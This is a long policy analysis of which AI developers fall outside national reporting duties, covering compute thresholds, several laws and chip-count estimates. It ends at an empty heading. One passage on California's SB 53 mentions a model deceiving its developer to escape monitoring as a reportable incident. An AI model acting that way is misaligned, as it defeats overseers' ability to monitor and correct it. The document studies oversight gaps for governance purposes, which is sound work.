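# AI Developers That No National Reporting Duty Reaches: Who They Are and How to Estimate What They Do

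## What company reports can show, and who files none

Under proposals for international monitoring of artificial intelligence (AI), governments would track who builds the most capable AI systems and on what scale, and would share what they learn. In most designs, developers would tell their governments what they train, and the governments would pass the information on. Such a system would miss any AI development that is not reported to any authority in the system, so a government that intends to rely on the reports needs some idea of how much they leave out.

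### From a developer's notice to a shared record

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, describes a reporting chain that would begin with a developer notifying its host government, or a designated international body, before training a highly capable model. The companies that rent out computing hardware would check the notice before giving the developer large-scale access.

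*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) lists four kinds of information that companies would have to give a government: planned training runs, security precautions, large data centres and foreign cloud jobs, and the results of safety tests. An international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) would align the national regimes and monitor them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty along similar lines, under which each state would report training runs above a set size that it or anyone in its jurisdiction carries out.

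Chemical weapons control already works this way. In India, a chemical plant submits a declaration to the National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention, which files it with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), according to the Authority's *Guidelines for filling-up declaration forms*. Britain also sends the OPCW detailed declarations on its plant sites every year, according to its energy ministry, DESNZ. The OPCW inspects some sites worldwide.

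For AI, only the national end of the chain exists, and only in some places. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) names two regulators that can receive confidential reports from developers, California's Office of Emergency Services and the EU AI Office. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) notes that the US federal government's AI testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has no mandate to compel incident reports. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30 percent had relatively stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) examined legal provisions outside the leading AI powers and found that more than half of those calling for monitoring left the regulated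 party to monitor itself, while only 14 percent named anyone else.

A reporting duty is a legal obligation on an AI developer to tell a public authority about its models, training runs or incidents. A participating state is one that imposes such a duty and shares what developers report with the international system. Sharing matters as much as the duty itself, because a company can report fully to its own government and still remain in the blind spot if that government doesn't pass the information on.

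### What the reports count

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations performed during training, when a model learns from data. It is counted in FLOP, where one FLOP is one operation on decimal numbers. Belfield puts OpenAI's GPT-2 at about 2×10^21 FLOP and the later GPT-4 at about 2×10^25, ten thousand times as much.

AI chips are the specialised data-centre processors that do this work. Their computing power is commonly measured in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip, or about 10^15 operations a second at peak. If each chip averaged 40 percent of its peak, a training run of 10^26 FLOP would need roughly 29,000 H100s for 100 days.

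Many monitoring plans count compute, rather than something more closely tied to danger, because chips are easier to track. Sastry, Heim and colleagues observe in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that people can easily copy and share data, algorithms and trained models. Computing hardware, by contrast, is physical and measurable, and a handful of firms dominate the key steps of its production. A large training run also needs thousands of chips in one place and enough electricity to power them.

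A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies, typically 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. It serves as a proxy for capability. Belfield explains that a developer can state the size of a run in advance, whereas governments often learn what a model can do only after its developer has trained or even released it. The choice of threshold strongly affects which runs go unreported. Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that would require approval and monitoring from 10^22 FLOP and prohibit training above 10^24. They estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4×10^24 FLOP, so their treaty would have prohibited that run, but a reporting duty that begins at 10^25 would not have covered it.

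A model's weights are the numbers it acquires in training, and an open-weight model is one whose developer has published them for anyone to download. According to Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, the weights of the leading open models take up around one terabyte, small enough to fit on a portable drive. Barnett also notes that a model that needed 10,000 or 100,000 processors to train can run on a single cluster of a few. Once the weights are published, the developer cannot in practice recall the copies, and the Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* adds that others can retrain a released model to get around its safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put the leading open models less than a year behind the leading closed ones.

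### Why a seismometer needs no treaty and a report does

Arms control has one large monitoring system that does not start from anyone's report. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits all nuclear explosions, and its organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO, monitors for them. CTBTO's *The International Monitoring System* describes a network that will have 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries when complete. Seismic stations measure shock waves in the ground, and three other types of station detect sound in the oceans, very low-frequency sound in the air, and airborne radioactive particles and gases.

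The CTBTO's network has detected nuclear tests by North Korea, which has neither signed nor ratified the test-ban treaty and owes the organisation no declarations. When North Korea set off its first nuclear device on 9 October 2006, the explosion was small and the network was only 60 percent operational. CTBTO's *Detecting Nuclear Weapon Test Explosions* records that more than 20 seismic stations still detected it. Two weeks later, a station at Yellowknife in Canada, 7,500 kilometres away, found traces of xenon-133, a radioactive gas, which confirmed that the explosion was nuclear. In February 2013, member states had data on the third test before North Korea announced it.

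A company report exists only where a law requires one and the company complies. *From Particles to Policy (2026)*, a paper on governing solar geoengineering, compares a range of international regimes and finds that most of them check figures that states report about themselves. The nuclear test-ban network is unusual because its sensors supply the primary evidence directly. Its seismometers, for example, record an explosion whoever caused it. The network does this even though the test-ban treaty has never entered into force, whereas a reporting duty produces no reports until the law applies.

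The sensors that monitor nuclear testing also have a blind spot, for small explosions. The CTBTO (2026) said in February that its network can identify explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. In June 2020 the network recorded two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart, but the CTBTO could not establish their cause from that data alone. The United States alleges that China carried out a nuclear test, which China denies (Al Arabiya, *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test*, 2026). The 500-tonne floor depends on physics and the placing of stations, so whether a state has signed the treaty does not affect it. A compute threshold, by contrast, is a floor only inside participating states, and a run of any size elsewhere can go unreported.

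AI currently has no equivalent of the seismometers that detect nuclear tests from a distance. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, concludes that states cannot reliably learn the details of one another's computations without cooperation. Outsiders can see in broad terms what a country invests in chips and power, but a data centre draws electricity and gives off heat whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions with an old one. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, proposes continuous monitoring modelled on the nuclear test-ban network, using data on power grids, chip exports and cloud use, along with telemetry that developers volunteer. Much of that information would still come from companies or governments that chose or were required to provide it.

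### False reports, unfiled reports and reports that nobody owes

A reporting system can fail in three ways, and the remedies have little in common.

A company's report can be false. In the 1990s the IAEA found discrepancies in North Korea's declarations of its nuclear material, an episode that *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) cites as a precedent for AI. The European Union could face the same problem, because providers describe their own training data to the AI Office, and *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) finds no continuous check that the descriptions are accurate. A report can also be wrong because a developer may not know everything that happens on its own machines. *Deviant Machines* (2026) calls unrecorded AI incidents a "dark figure", the criminologists' term for crimes that never enter the official statistics, and mentions that Anthropic's first scan of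 its own systems missed one of four incidents. Audits work against false reports because the authority already has a document to check.

Those who owe a report may also fail to file it. The standard nuclear example is Iran's undeclared enrichment facilities, which the IAEA uncovered in the early 2000s. At sea, crews trying to avoid sanctions or fishing rules switch off their ships' legally required transponders. An AI company that trained a model above the threshold without notifying the authority would be doing much the same. If the authority knows the company exists, it can enforce the duty by writing to the company, fining it or inspecting it.

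Finally, a report may be missing because nobody was required to file one. The developer has broken no law, and the authority has no document to audit or overdue form to chase, so it cannot tell from the missing report whether the developer is active. Compliance statistics don't capture this gap, so it has to be estimated. Even if every company covered by a reporting system complied, the system could still miss a large share of the world's AI development.

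When the authority cannot identify a developer, there is less of a clear distinction between a developer that fails to file a required report and one that has no duty to file. The law may require a report, but the authority cannot send a reminder if it does not know who organised the training run. The estimate of the blind spot includes such cases, but not known companies that withhold reports or file false ones.

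Reports from companies that do file can also have gaps. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* notes that when reporting is tied to model releases, work unconnected with a particular release may never appear, including the use of unreleased models for research. A regulator can narrow this gap by asking a company it already knows for more information, but the four groups below are harder to reach.

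### Four groups that file no report

The first group consists of companies in states outside the system. DeepSeek, the Chinese developer of R1, would be an example if the United States and Europe built a shared record and China stayed out. Chinese law has its own reporting requirements, but Beijing would not be passing the reports on to the members. A UN scientific panel found that two countries hold roughly 90 percent of the compute behind the world's leading AI systems, as The Next Web reported in *UN’s first global AI science panel warns the window…* (2026). If either country stayed out, no number of smaller members could fill the gap.

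State-run and military projects form another group, because a duty on companies does not bind a defence ministry. A well-known example is Project Maven, which the US Defense Department began in 2017 to pick out objects in drone footage. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted would also bind states, though Barnett doubts that governments would readily open sensitive military data centres to chip tracking. Sastry and colleagues single out specialised military AI as a use that can pose major risks even with little compute.

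Another group is open-weight developers and the people who build on their models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B falls below the usual thresholds, at about 5×10^24 FLOP by the estimate that Scher and colleagues use. OpenAI is well known, but the people who have downloaded the model and trained it further are harder to count, because each starts from a finished model and adds only a little compute.

The last group is training spread across many small sites, which takes two forms. In distributed training, one organisation splits a run among several sites that it owns or rents, so that each hardware provider sees only a modest job. In decentralised training, many independent participants train one model together over the internet. The start-up Prime Intellect used this method in 2024 to train INTELLECT-1, a ten-billion-parameter model, on machines on three continents. It announced the run, but organisers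 who wanted to stay anonymous could use the same method. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that spreading a large run over several data centres will reduce efficiency only slightly. They call this assumption pessimistic. It is reasonable for planning, but it is not a measurement of what developers can do today.

The groups overlap. DeepSeek published R1's weights, which puts the company in both the first group and the third. The simplest rule is to count the original training run once, under the country where it took place, and to count later modifications by others as open-weight development.

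### The order of the estimate

The estimate first requires separating the developers that present laws cover from those they do not. It then requires a measure of size and a world total to compare the unreported part with. Training compute is the obvious candidate for that measure, but not the only one. The World Internet Conference, for example, defines frontier AI by capability and sets no compute threshold.

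Once those two are available, one can count each of the four groups separately, because the evidence for a foreign company differs in quality from the evidence for a secret laboratory. The next step is to project the counts forward. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 a year. A capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would therefore take about 10^25 in two years at the slowest rate, or in seven months at the fastest. The last step is to check the result against evidence that does not come from developers, such as chip sales, power use, satellite images and the testimony of insiders.

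## Which developers present laws reach

In December 2026, five sets of rules determine most of what governments can require AI developers to report about their largest models: the EU AI Act, California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), New York's RAISE Act, South Korea's AI Basic Act and China's rules on generative AI services. Only the national part of the reporting chain exists so far, so strictly speaking no states are participating in an international monitoring system yet. SB 53, for example, lets California forward incident reports to its legislature, its governor, the federal government and state agencies, but does not list any foreign authority. This section identifies the developers that a monitoring system would reach if these governments began to pool the information they collect under their present laws.

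### The American duties come from the states

The United States had a national reporting duty for about fifteen months. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 directed companies to report planned and ongoing training runs above 10^26 FLOP to the federal government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. The law firm Goodwin (2025) calls it the country's first safety legislation for frontier AI, meaning the most capable current models. The statute, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. That total includes operations from the original training run and from the developer's later fine-tuning (further training for particular tasks), reinforcement learning (training by rewarding good outputs) or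 other material changes. A frontier developer is any person who has trained or started to train such a model.

Every frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The definition of an incident is narrow, and a theft of model weights that hurts nobody will generally not qualify. However, a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring can qualify without any injury if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

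The developer must also publish a transparency report whenever it releases a new frontier model. The report must include the release date, the languages the model supports and its intended uses. It does not have to state the amount of training compute, so readers cannot use these reports to add up the compute used in Californian training runs.

Developers whose annual revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. They must send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of the risks from using frontier models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. A company becomes a frontier developer on the day it starts a training run that it intends to take past 10^26 operations, but it does not have to tell the state before or when the run starts.

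New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Hochul signed the original bill in December 2025 and, in March 2026, amendments that bring it close to California's law (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). Both laws use the same 10^26 definition. The original bill used compute to identify the large developers with the heaviest duties, but the final version uses California's revenue figure instead (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). The amendments also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. Developers will have to file disclosures with the state and report safety incidents to it within 72 hours. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will write the detailed rules (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier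 AI Models*, 2026), so some of what New York will receive is still unsettled.

Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

Congress has passed no equivalent. Anthropic has circulated draft text for a federal bill to a small number of congressional offices, according to its head of federal affairs, quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. At the end of November, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, attacked a proposed federal cutoff of 10^25 FLOP as a burden on smaller developers, EconoTimes reports in *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. A federal duty could also change where reports go, because SB 53 lets California accept compliance with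 an equivalent federal incident rule in place of its own, even if the federal rule sends no reports to the state.

California may widen its own law first. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) presents recommendations that include baseline standards for all AI companies and broader incident reporting. These are proposals, so the 10^26 threshold still applies. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) lists which companies the rules should cover among the choices California still has to make to implement SB 53.

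### Europe, South Korea and China

The EU AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. If training took more than 10^25 FLOP, the Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk, and the provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or of learning that the model will cross it. Developers allocate compute well in advance, so the notice can be due during training. Of the five sets of rules, this one comes closest to the notice before training that the UN Scientific Advisory Board's brief describes.

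Providers of these models must also report serious incidents to the AI Office, the Commission's unit for general-purpose AI. A provider based outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it. The Commission can designate a model trained with less than 10^25 floating-point operations as a systemic risk on other grounds, such as its capabilities or its number of users. Makers of smaller general-purpose models mostly have to keep technical documentation and give it to the AI Office on request. The duties have applied since August 2025, and the Act allows the Commission to impose fines for breaches from August 2026.

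South Korea's AI Basic Act came into force on 22 January 2026. A decree sets the threshold for its safety duties at 10^26 FLOP and adds conditions about how advanced the system is and how seriously it could affect people. A company whose system meets these criteria must assess and manage the system's risks throughout its life and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The Act also covers conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or Korean users. Foreign companies above certain thresholds, such as a million daily users in Korea, must appoint a domestic agent. The government has promised a grace period of at least a year before it imposes fines, so there is little enforcement so far to judge the law by.

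China's main duty has no compute threshold. The Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, cover services that offer generated text, images, sound or video to the public in mainland China. A provider whose service could influence public opinion, such as a popular chatbot, must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China. The measures exempt companies and research institutes that develop generative AI without offering it to the Chinese public. If a foreign service breaks the rules, the Administration can have it blocked.

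A Chinese filing describes a product and a European notice describes a model, so someone combining the two would know that both companies exist but could not compare the sizes of their training runs.

### Where a developer sits and where it sells

A law can reach a developer that has customers in the territory or a presence there, such as a registered office, staff or a data centre. A presence gives an authority premises to inspect and assets from which to collect fines. When a developer has only customers there, the authority's main threat is to bar it from the market, which works as long as the developer values that market.

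Laws in Europe, South Korea and China apply to developers mainly because they serve those markets. New York's law uses both market and location, since it covers models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state, according to the insurance publisher IRMI. California's SB 53 doesn't mention location in its definition of a frontier developer. But a Californian court can only hear a case against a company that has some connection to the state, so the law probably reaches fewer developers than its wording suggests.

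Neither route covers a foreign developer with no presence or customers in any of these places, however large its training run. Such a developer might serve only its home market or its own government.

Laws that apply only to what developers offer on the domestic market also miss some domestic developers. A company in Paris could train a model above 10^25 FLOP and use it only internally without having to notify the AI Office, because it would not have placed the model on the market. Under the Act's preamble, however, internal use still counts as placing a model on the market if it is essential to a product or service for others, or if it affects the rights of people in the EU. A company in Shanghai that sold only to customers abroad would similarly fall outside China's Interim Measures.

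California goes furthest on internal use because it requires large frontier developers to submit risk summaries for models they have not released. The revenue test weakens this requirement. A start-up can raise billions of dollars from investors and train a very large model before it sells anything. With revenue below $500 million, it would have to report to California on an unreleased model only if a critical incident occurred.

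### Most Claude models fall below 10^26

A company well within the reach of a law can still have models that fall below its threshold. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published in early December 2026 by Anthropic's chief science officer, gives data on the training of the company's models. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that set new performance records. Kaplan attributes this to rapid progress in algorithms.

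The figure seems to cover all of the training. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, cites a social media clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other work after the initial training. The post also quotes Anthropic as saying that many of the models used "considerably less" than 10^26.

Sacks puts leading models at about 10^27, at least ten times as much. The two figures could both be right if Sacks means only the few largest runs. Another LessWrong user, replying to backslashN, guesses that the biggest Claude models, Mythos and Fable, exceeded 10^26, based on assumptions about prices and hardware. Kaplan's figure deserves more weight because Anthropic knows how much compute it used, but it covers only one developer, and Kaplan gives no number for any single model.

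"Most" implies that at least one Claude model released in 2026 reached 10^26 FLOP or more. One such model makes Anthropic a frontier developer under SB 53, and its revenue makes it a large frontier developer. But the duties apply only to its frontier models. A Claude model trained with 8×10^25 FLOP needs no transparency report under SB 53, and the quarterly summaries need not mention it. If that model were involved in a serious incident, the statute would encourage but not require Anthropic to report it.

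California's SB 53 uses revenue only to separate large frontier developers from small ones, and a company has to pass 10^26 operations of training compute to count as either. A developer with $50 billion in sales and no model above that threshold would have no duties under the law. New York's definition will have the same effect from January, and South Korea's safety duties also start at 10^26 operations.

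The European threshold is ten times lower, so Anthropic would have to notify the Commission of the 8×10^25 model if it sold the model in the EU. Kaplan's statement gives only an upper limit, so some Claude models may also fall below 10^25. The Act's documentation duty would still apply to those models, and the Commission could still designate them.

An estimate of the blind spot therefore depends on whether it counts developers or models. A monitoring system based only on the American state laws would list Anthropic as a reporting company but could lack a required report on most of the models it released this year. Anthropic voluntarily publishes a good deal about those models, but a monitoring system can't assume that every company will do the same. The definitions in SB 53 may change, since California's Department of Technology must review them every year, starting by 1 January 2027.

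### Compute that the legal counts leave out

Whether a model crosses a threshold also depends on which computations the law counts. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, and writers from Google DeepMind examined this in 2025. They note that when the EU drafted its Act, 90 to 99 percent of training compute went into pre-training, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text. Developers have since moved much of the work into stages that the legal definitions cover poorly.

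One of these is distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher". DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of its teacher's performance with 3 percent of the compute used to train the teacher. Laws typically count only the compute from the student's own training run. Suppose a company trains a teacher with 3×10^26 FLOP, keeps it in-house and releases a student trained with 3×10^25. SB 53 adds earlier compute when a developer modifies an existing model, but a student trained from scratch on a teacher's outputs is arguably a new model, in which case the released student would fall below SB 53's compute threshold. Only a large company would still have to cover the teacher in its summaries on internal use.

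Developers also use existing models to write training material for new ones. Generating this synthetic data accounted for about a quarter of the pre-training compute budget of Microsoft's phi-4, a share Epoch calls relatively extreme. The EU AI Act counts this compute, Biden's executive order did not, and SB 53's definition does not mention it. A developer that spent 9×10^25 FLOP on training and 2×10^25 on producing the data would cross 10^26 only if the law counted both.

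Epoch finds that existing rules also ignore the compute used to build reward models, which are separate models that score another model's answers during reinforcement learning. A developer may have to generate and process millions of responses to build a good one.

Even a complete count would weight every operation equally, although some add far more capability than others. Epoch gives the example of OpenAI's o1, which it believes is GPT-4o with extra training in step-by-step reasoning. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, GPT-4o scored 48 percent and o1 scored 77 percent. Epoch's best guess is that the extra training took less than a tenth of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o, though some of the gain came from letting the model work longer on each question. A developer just below a threshold could make a similar improvement and stay below it. Tools such as web search and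 coding environments can raise performance further without more training.

Epoch would keep compute thresholds as a way to choose which models deserve a closer look, and add evaluations of what those models can do. An auditor can check the compute figure after a training run, and it allows comparison between companies.

These omissions also affect estimates made outside government. Epoch's training compute figures include pre-training and post-training but leave out work such as generating synthetic data. An estimate of the unreported share of development based on these figures will undercount the compute used for both reported and unreported models. The error in that share will be small if all developers train in much the same way, but larger if those outside the reporting system rely more on distillation than those inside it.

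### Five developers and the duties they owe

The following developers are invented, but each resembles a kind that exists or soon could.

- A Californian laboratory with $2 billion in revenue has trained one model with 2×10^26 FLOP and three with 6×10^25 each. It sells all four in the United States, Europe and South Korea.
- A Chinese company has trained a model with 3×10^25 FLOP. It runs a public chatbot in China and offers the weights for download worldwide, including in the EU.
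- A research institute in a Gulf state has trained a model with 2×10^26 FLOP that only its own staff use.
- A US federal defence laboratory has trained a classified model of the same size.
- A volunteer network has trained a model with 10^24 FLOP over the internet and published the weights.

| Developer | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | South Korea AI Basic Act | China's Interim Measures |
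|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Californian laboratory | Yes, all four models | Largest model only | Largest model only | Largest model only, if it meets the decree's other conditions | No, not offered to the public in China |
| Chinese open-weight company | Yes, because the weights are on offer in the EU | No, below 10^26 | No, below 10^26 | No, below 10^26 | Yes, for the chatbot |
| Gulf research institute | No, not on the market | Doubtful, no link to the state | No, no activity in New York | No, no effect on Korean users | No, not offered to the public in China |
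| US defence laboratory | No | No | No | No | No |
| Volunteer network | No notice due, below 10^25 | No, below 10^26 | No, below 10^26 | No, below 10^26 | No, unless someone offers it as a public service in China |

Only the first two have a duty to report to any authority, and the EU is the only authority entitled to reports from both. The Chinese company's duty to the EU may have little practical effect if it has no office or paying customers there.

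The answers in the defence laboratory's row are the most certain. It places nothing on any market, the European and Korean laws exclude military uses, and an American state cannot directly regulate a federal agency. The Gulf institute's position could change quickly, because it would have to notify the Commission within two weeks if it began selling access to European customers. The volunteer network has no reporting duty because its model is small. If it used more than 10^26 operations in training, SB 53 would apply to the "person" who trained the model, and a Californian official would first have to determine who that person was.

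Together the five developers used about 8.1×10^26 FLOP. Pooled reports from all five jurisdictions would include some record of the models behind 4.1×10^26 FLOP, or about half. Europe's reports alone would cover the same half. Reports from only California and New York would cover a quarter, because they would omit the Californian laboratory's three smaller models and the Chinese model.

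## Choosing a measure of size and a world total

Three of the five invented developers (60 percent) don't have to report to anyone, and they used about half of the compute. Two of them trained models as large as the biggest reported one, so the best unreported model may be at least as good as the best reported one. A government that asks how much AI development goes unreported could therefore get three different answers: the number of unreported developers, their share of the world's AI compute, or the gap between the best unreported model and the best reported one.

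### When the measures disagree

The three answers can differ by much more than that. Suppose the world has 16 million H100-equivalents in operation. Outside the reporting system, 300 small firms have 500 each and a single state project has 1.5 million, about as many as Epoch AI estimates for Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest AI data centre it knows of. The small firms are almost all of the unreported developers, but together they hold less than 1 percent of the world's compute, while the state project holds over 9 percent. Suppose also that the state project mostly analyses surveillance video, and that its best general-purpose model is two years behind the frontier. If one of the small firms has retrained a leading open-weight model and is only four months behind, that firm matters more than the state project when developers are measured by capability.

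The number of developers is most useful for administration. An authority that wants to extend its reporting duty has to find each company, write to it and perhaps inspect it, so its workload grows with the number of companies. But the count depends heavily on who qualifies as a developer. If it includes everyone who has ever fine-tuned an open-weight model, it will be very large and of little use, so it needs to exclude developers below a minimum size.

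The share of compute is a better guide to what a developer could train. The state project could stop analysing video and use its chips to train a very large language model, and a government would want to know about this capacity even if nobody has yet used it that way.

The capability gap between reported and unreported models is the most direct measure of danger. If the best unreported model is four months behind, someone outside the reporting system can now do roughly what the best reported models could do four months ago. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put open-weight models four months behind the closed frontier in June. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gave a lag of six to seven months in October for skill in cyberattack and defence, so the gap depends on the ability tested. These figures compare open models with closed ones, and some open-weight developers do file reports, but the same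 method would work for unreported models that outsiders can obtain. Outsiders cannot test classified models, so the amount of compute behind them is often the best available clue to their abilities.

### Twenty million sold, fewer running

Calculating a share of compute requires a world total. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026), chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025.

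Some of those chips were not yet running. Epoch AI's *FAQ* on chip ownership explains that makers record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a firm that assembles servers. The servers then have to reach a data centre and be installed. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, put its installation time at about three months in May 2025 and had cut it to weeks by the end of the year. Makers were selling about 4 million H100-equivalents a quarter by then, so the estimate of how many were operating at the end of 2025 depends heavily on the whole delay from sale to operation. It is about 16 million if the delay was one quarter and about 12 million if it was two.

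The sales figure is an estimate too, since most makers don't publish how many chips they sell. Nvidia, whose chips account for over 60 percent of the total, does publish its revenue from AI computing every quarter. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the sales data divides this revenue among chip models, using Nvidia's comments to investors, and divides each part by an estimated price. For the H100 and the similar H200 in 2025, that price is between $22,000 and $30,000, so a billion dollars of revenue could represent 33,000 to 45,000 chips.

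Shipment figures from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, provide a check on this method. He said that, excluding China, the company had shipped 4 million chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation by October 2025. The model estimates 4.3 million Hopper chips and about 2.5 million Blackwell chips. The Blackwell estimate is about 15 percent low, a modest error for a figure based on revenue and prices.

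The figures for other makers are weaker. For Google's own chips, called TPUs, the researchers start from the earnings of Broadcom, which supplies them, and an estimate of what each chip costs to make. For Huawei they rely on outside analysts. Epoch AI's *Changelog* shows how much such figures can change. In January 2026, Epoch AI raised its estimate of the capacity of Google's TPUs by 36 percent. In March, after Amazon disclosed its volumes, Epoch AI cut its count of Amazon's Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million. Each Trainium2 has about two-thirds the computing power of an H100, so this correction removed about 0.7 million H100-equivalents, less than 4 percent of the world total.

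Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* puts a 90 percent range of about a factor of 1.5 in either direction on most of its individual estimates. The total should be somewhat more certain if the errors for different chips partly cancel out. It still counts retired chips, which makes it too high, and leaves out some smaller makers, which makes it too low. Both effects are probably small.

A total based on sellers' records is especially useful for estimating unreported activity because it includes chips whose present owner nobody knows. If a smuggler buys Nvidia chips through a front company, Nvidia still records the revenue, so the total does not depend on buyers being honest. It would miss chips that a state designed and made in secret.

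The end-of-2025 figure is already old. In November 2026 Epoch AI reported that computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, cumulative sales would reach about 52 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, with perhaps 31 to 42 million operating. Broadcom alone shipped TPUs worth 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, a tenth of what all makers had sold by the end of 2025. The projection assumes steady growth and an unchanged delay between sale and operation, so the older total remains safer for calculating shares, as long as the compute being compared with it is from the same date.

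### Five developers and everyone else

In May, Epoch AI judged that the five frontier developers with the most compute probably had less than half of the world's operating compute at the end of 2025. It estimated that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had 20 to 30 percent, and that the frontier laboratories inside Google and Meta had about 15 percent. In September, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gave a figure for each developer. The last column of the table below compares these figures with 16 million operating chips.

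| Developer | H100-equivalents in use, December 2025 (median) | 90 percent range | Share of 16 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

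The medians add up to about 6.1 million chips, or 38 percent. If only 12 million chips were operating, they would make up 51 percent. But a longer delay would probably lower the figures for Google DeepMind and Meta too, because those depend on what their parent companies had installed. The share is therefore likely, but not certain, to be under half.

The evidence is best for OpenAI, which disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts that power into chips using the mix of models that Nvidia was selling at the time. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing gives 1.64 million, close to the 1.74 million in the table. The main source for Anthropic is a memo that OpenAI, a competitor, wrote for its own investors, so it is not a neutral source. The figures for Google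 DeepMind and Meta are wide ranges because neither Google nor Meta publishes how it divides its chips between frontier AI and other uses.

The share of the five has probably risen since. Epoch AI found in November that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, while world capacity grew 2.6-fold. Chips also provide more computing power per dollar over time, so the two companies' capacity should be growing faster than their spending.

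About 10 million H100-equivalents were running outside the five frontier developers at the end of 2025, but not all of them were hidden. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI, so much of what the frontier developers did not use was in the data centres of well-known companies. Other owners include smaller cloud firms such as CoreWeave, businesses that buy their own chips, and the US national laboratories. Nvidia made about 15 percent of its AI sales in 2025 to what it calls "sovereign AI" projects, which governments outside the United States support. Epoch AI believes that companies own most of these projects.

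Knowing who owns the chips is not enough to know what they are used for, since a cloud company's customers may keep their work private. But a large part of the 10 million was not training language models. Google and Meta use many of their chips to choose which advertisements and posts people see. About half of Google's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which rents out chips and also runs Google's Gemini models for business customers. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers on chips that the table leaves out, which may amount to a quarter of OpenAI's own fleet. Other chips run open-weight models, generate images and video, or serve research in biology and robotics.

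Frontier developers also do not spend most of their compute on final training runs. Epoch AI found that OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly equally between research and development and inference (running trained models for users). In 2024 research and development took a larger share, but most of that went to experiments rather than final training runs. Some of the models that the five finish may also go unreported, as the Claude models below 10^26 FLOP show. The 62 percent of compute outside the five is not an estimate of the blind spot, because it includes much ordinary business and excludes unreported work by companies that file reports.

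### From chips to training runs

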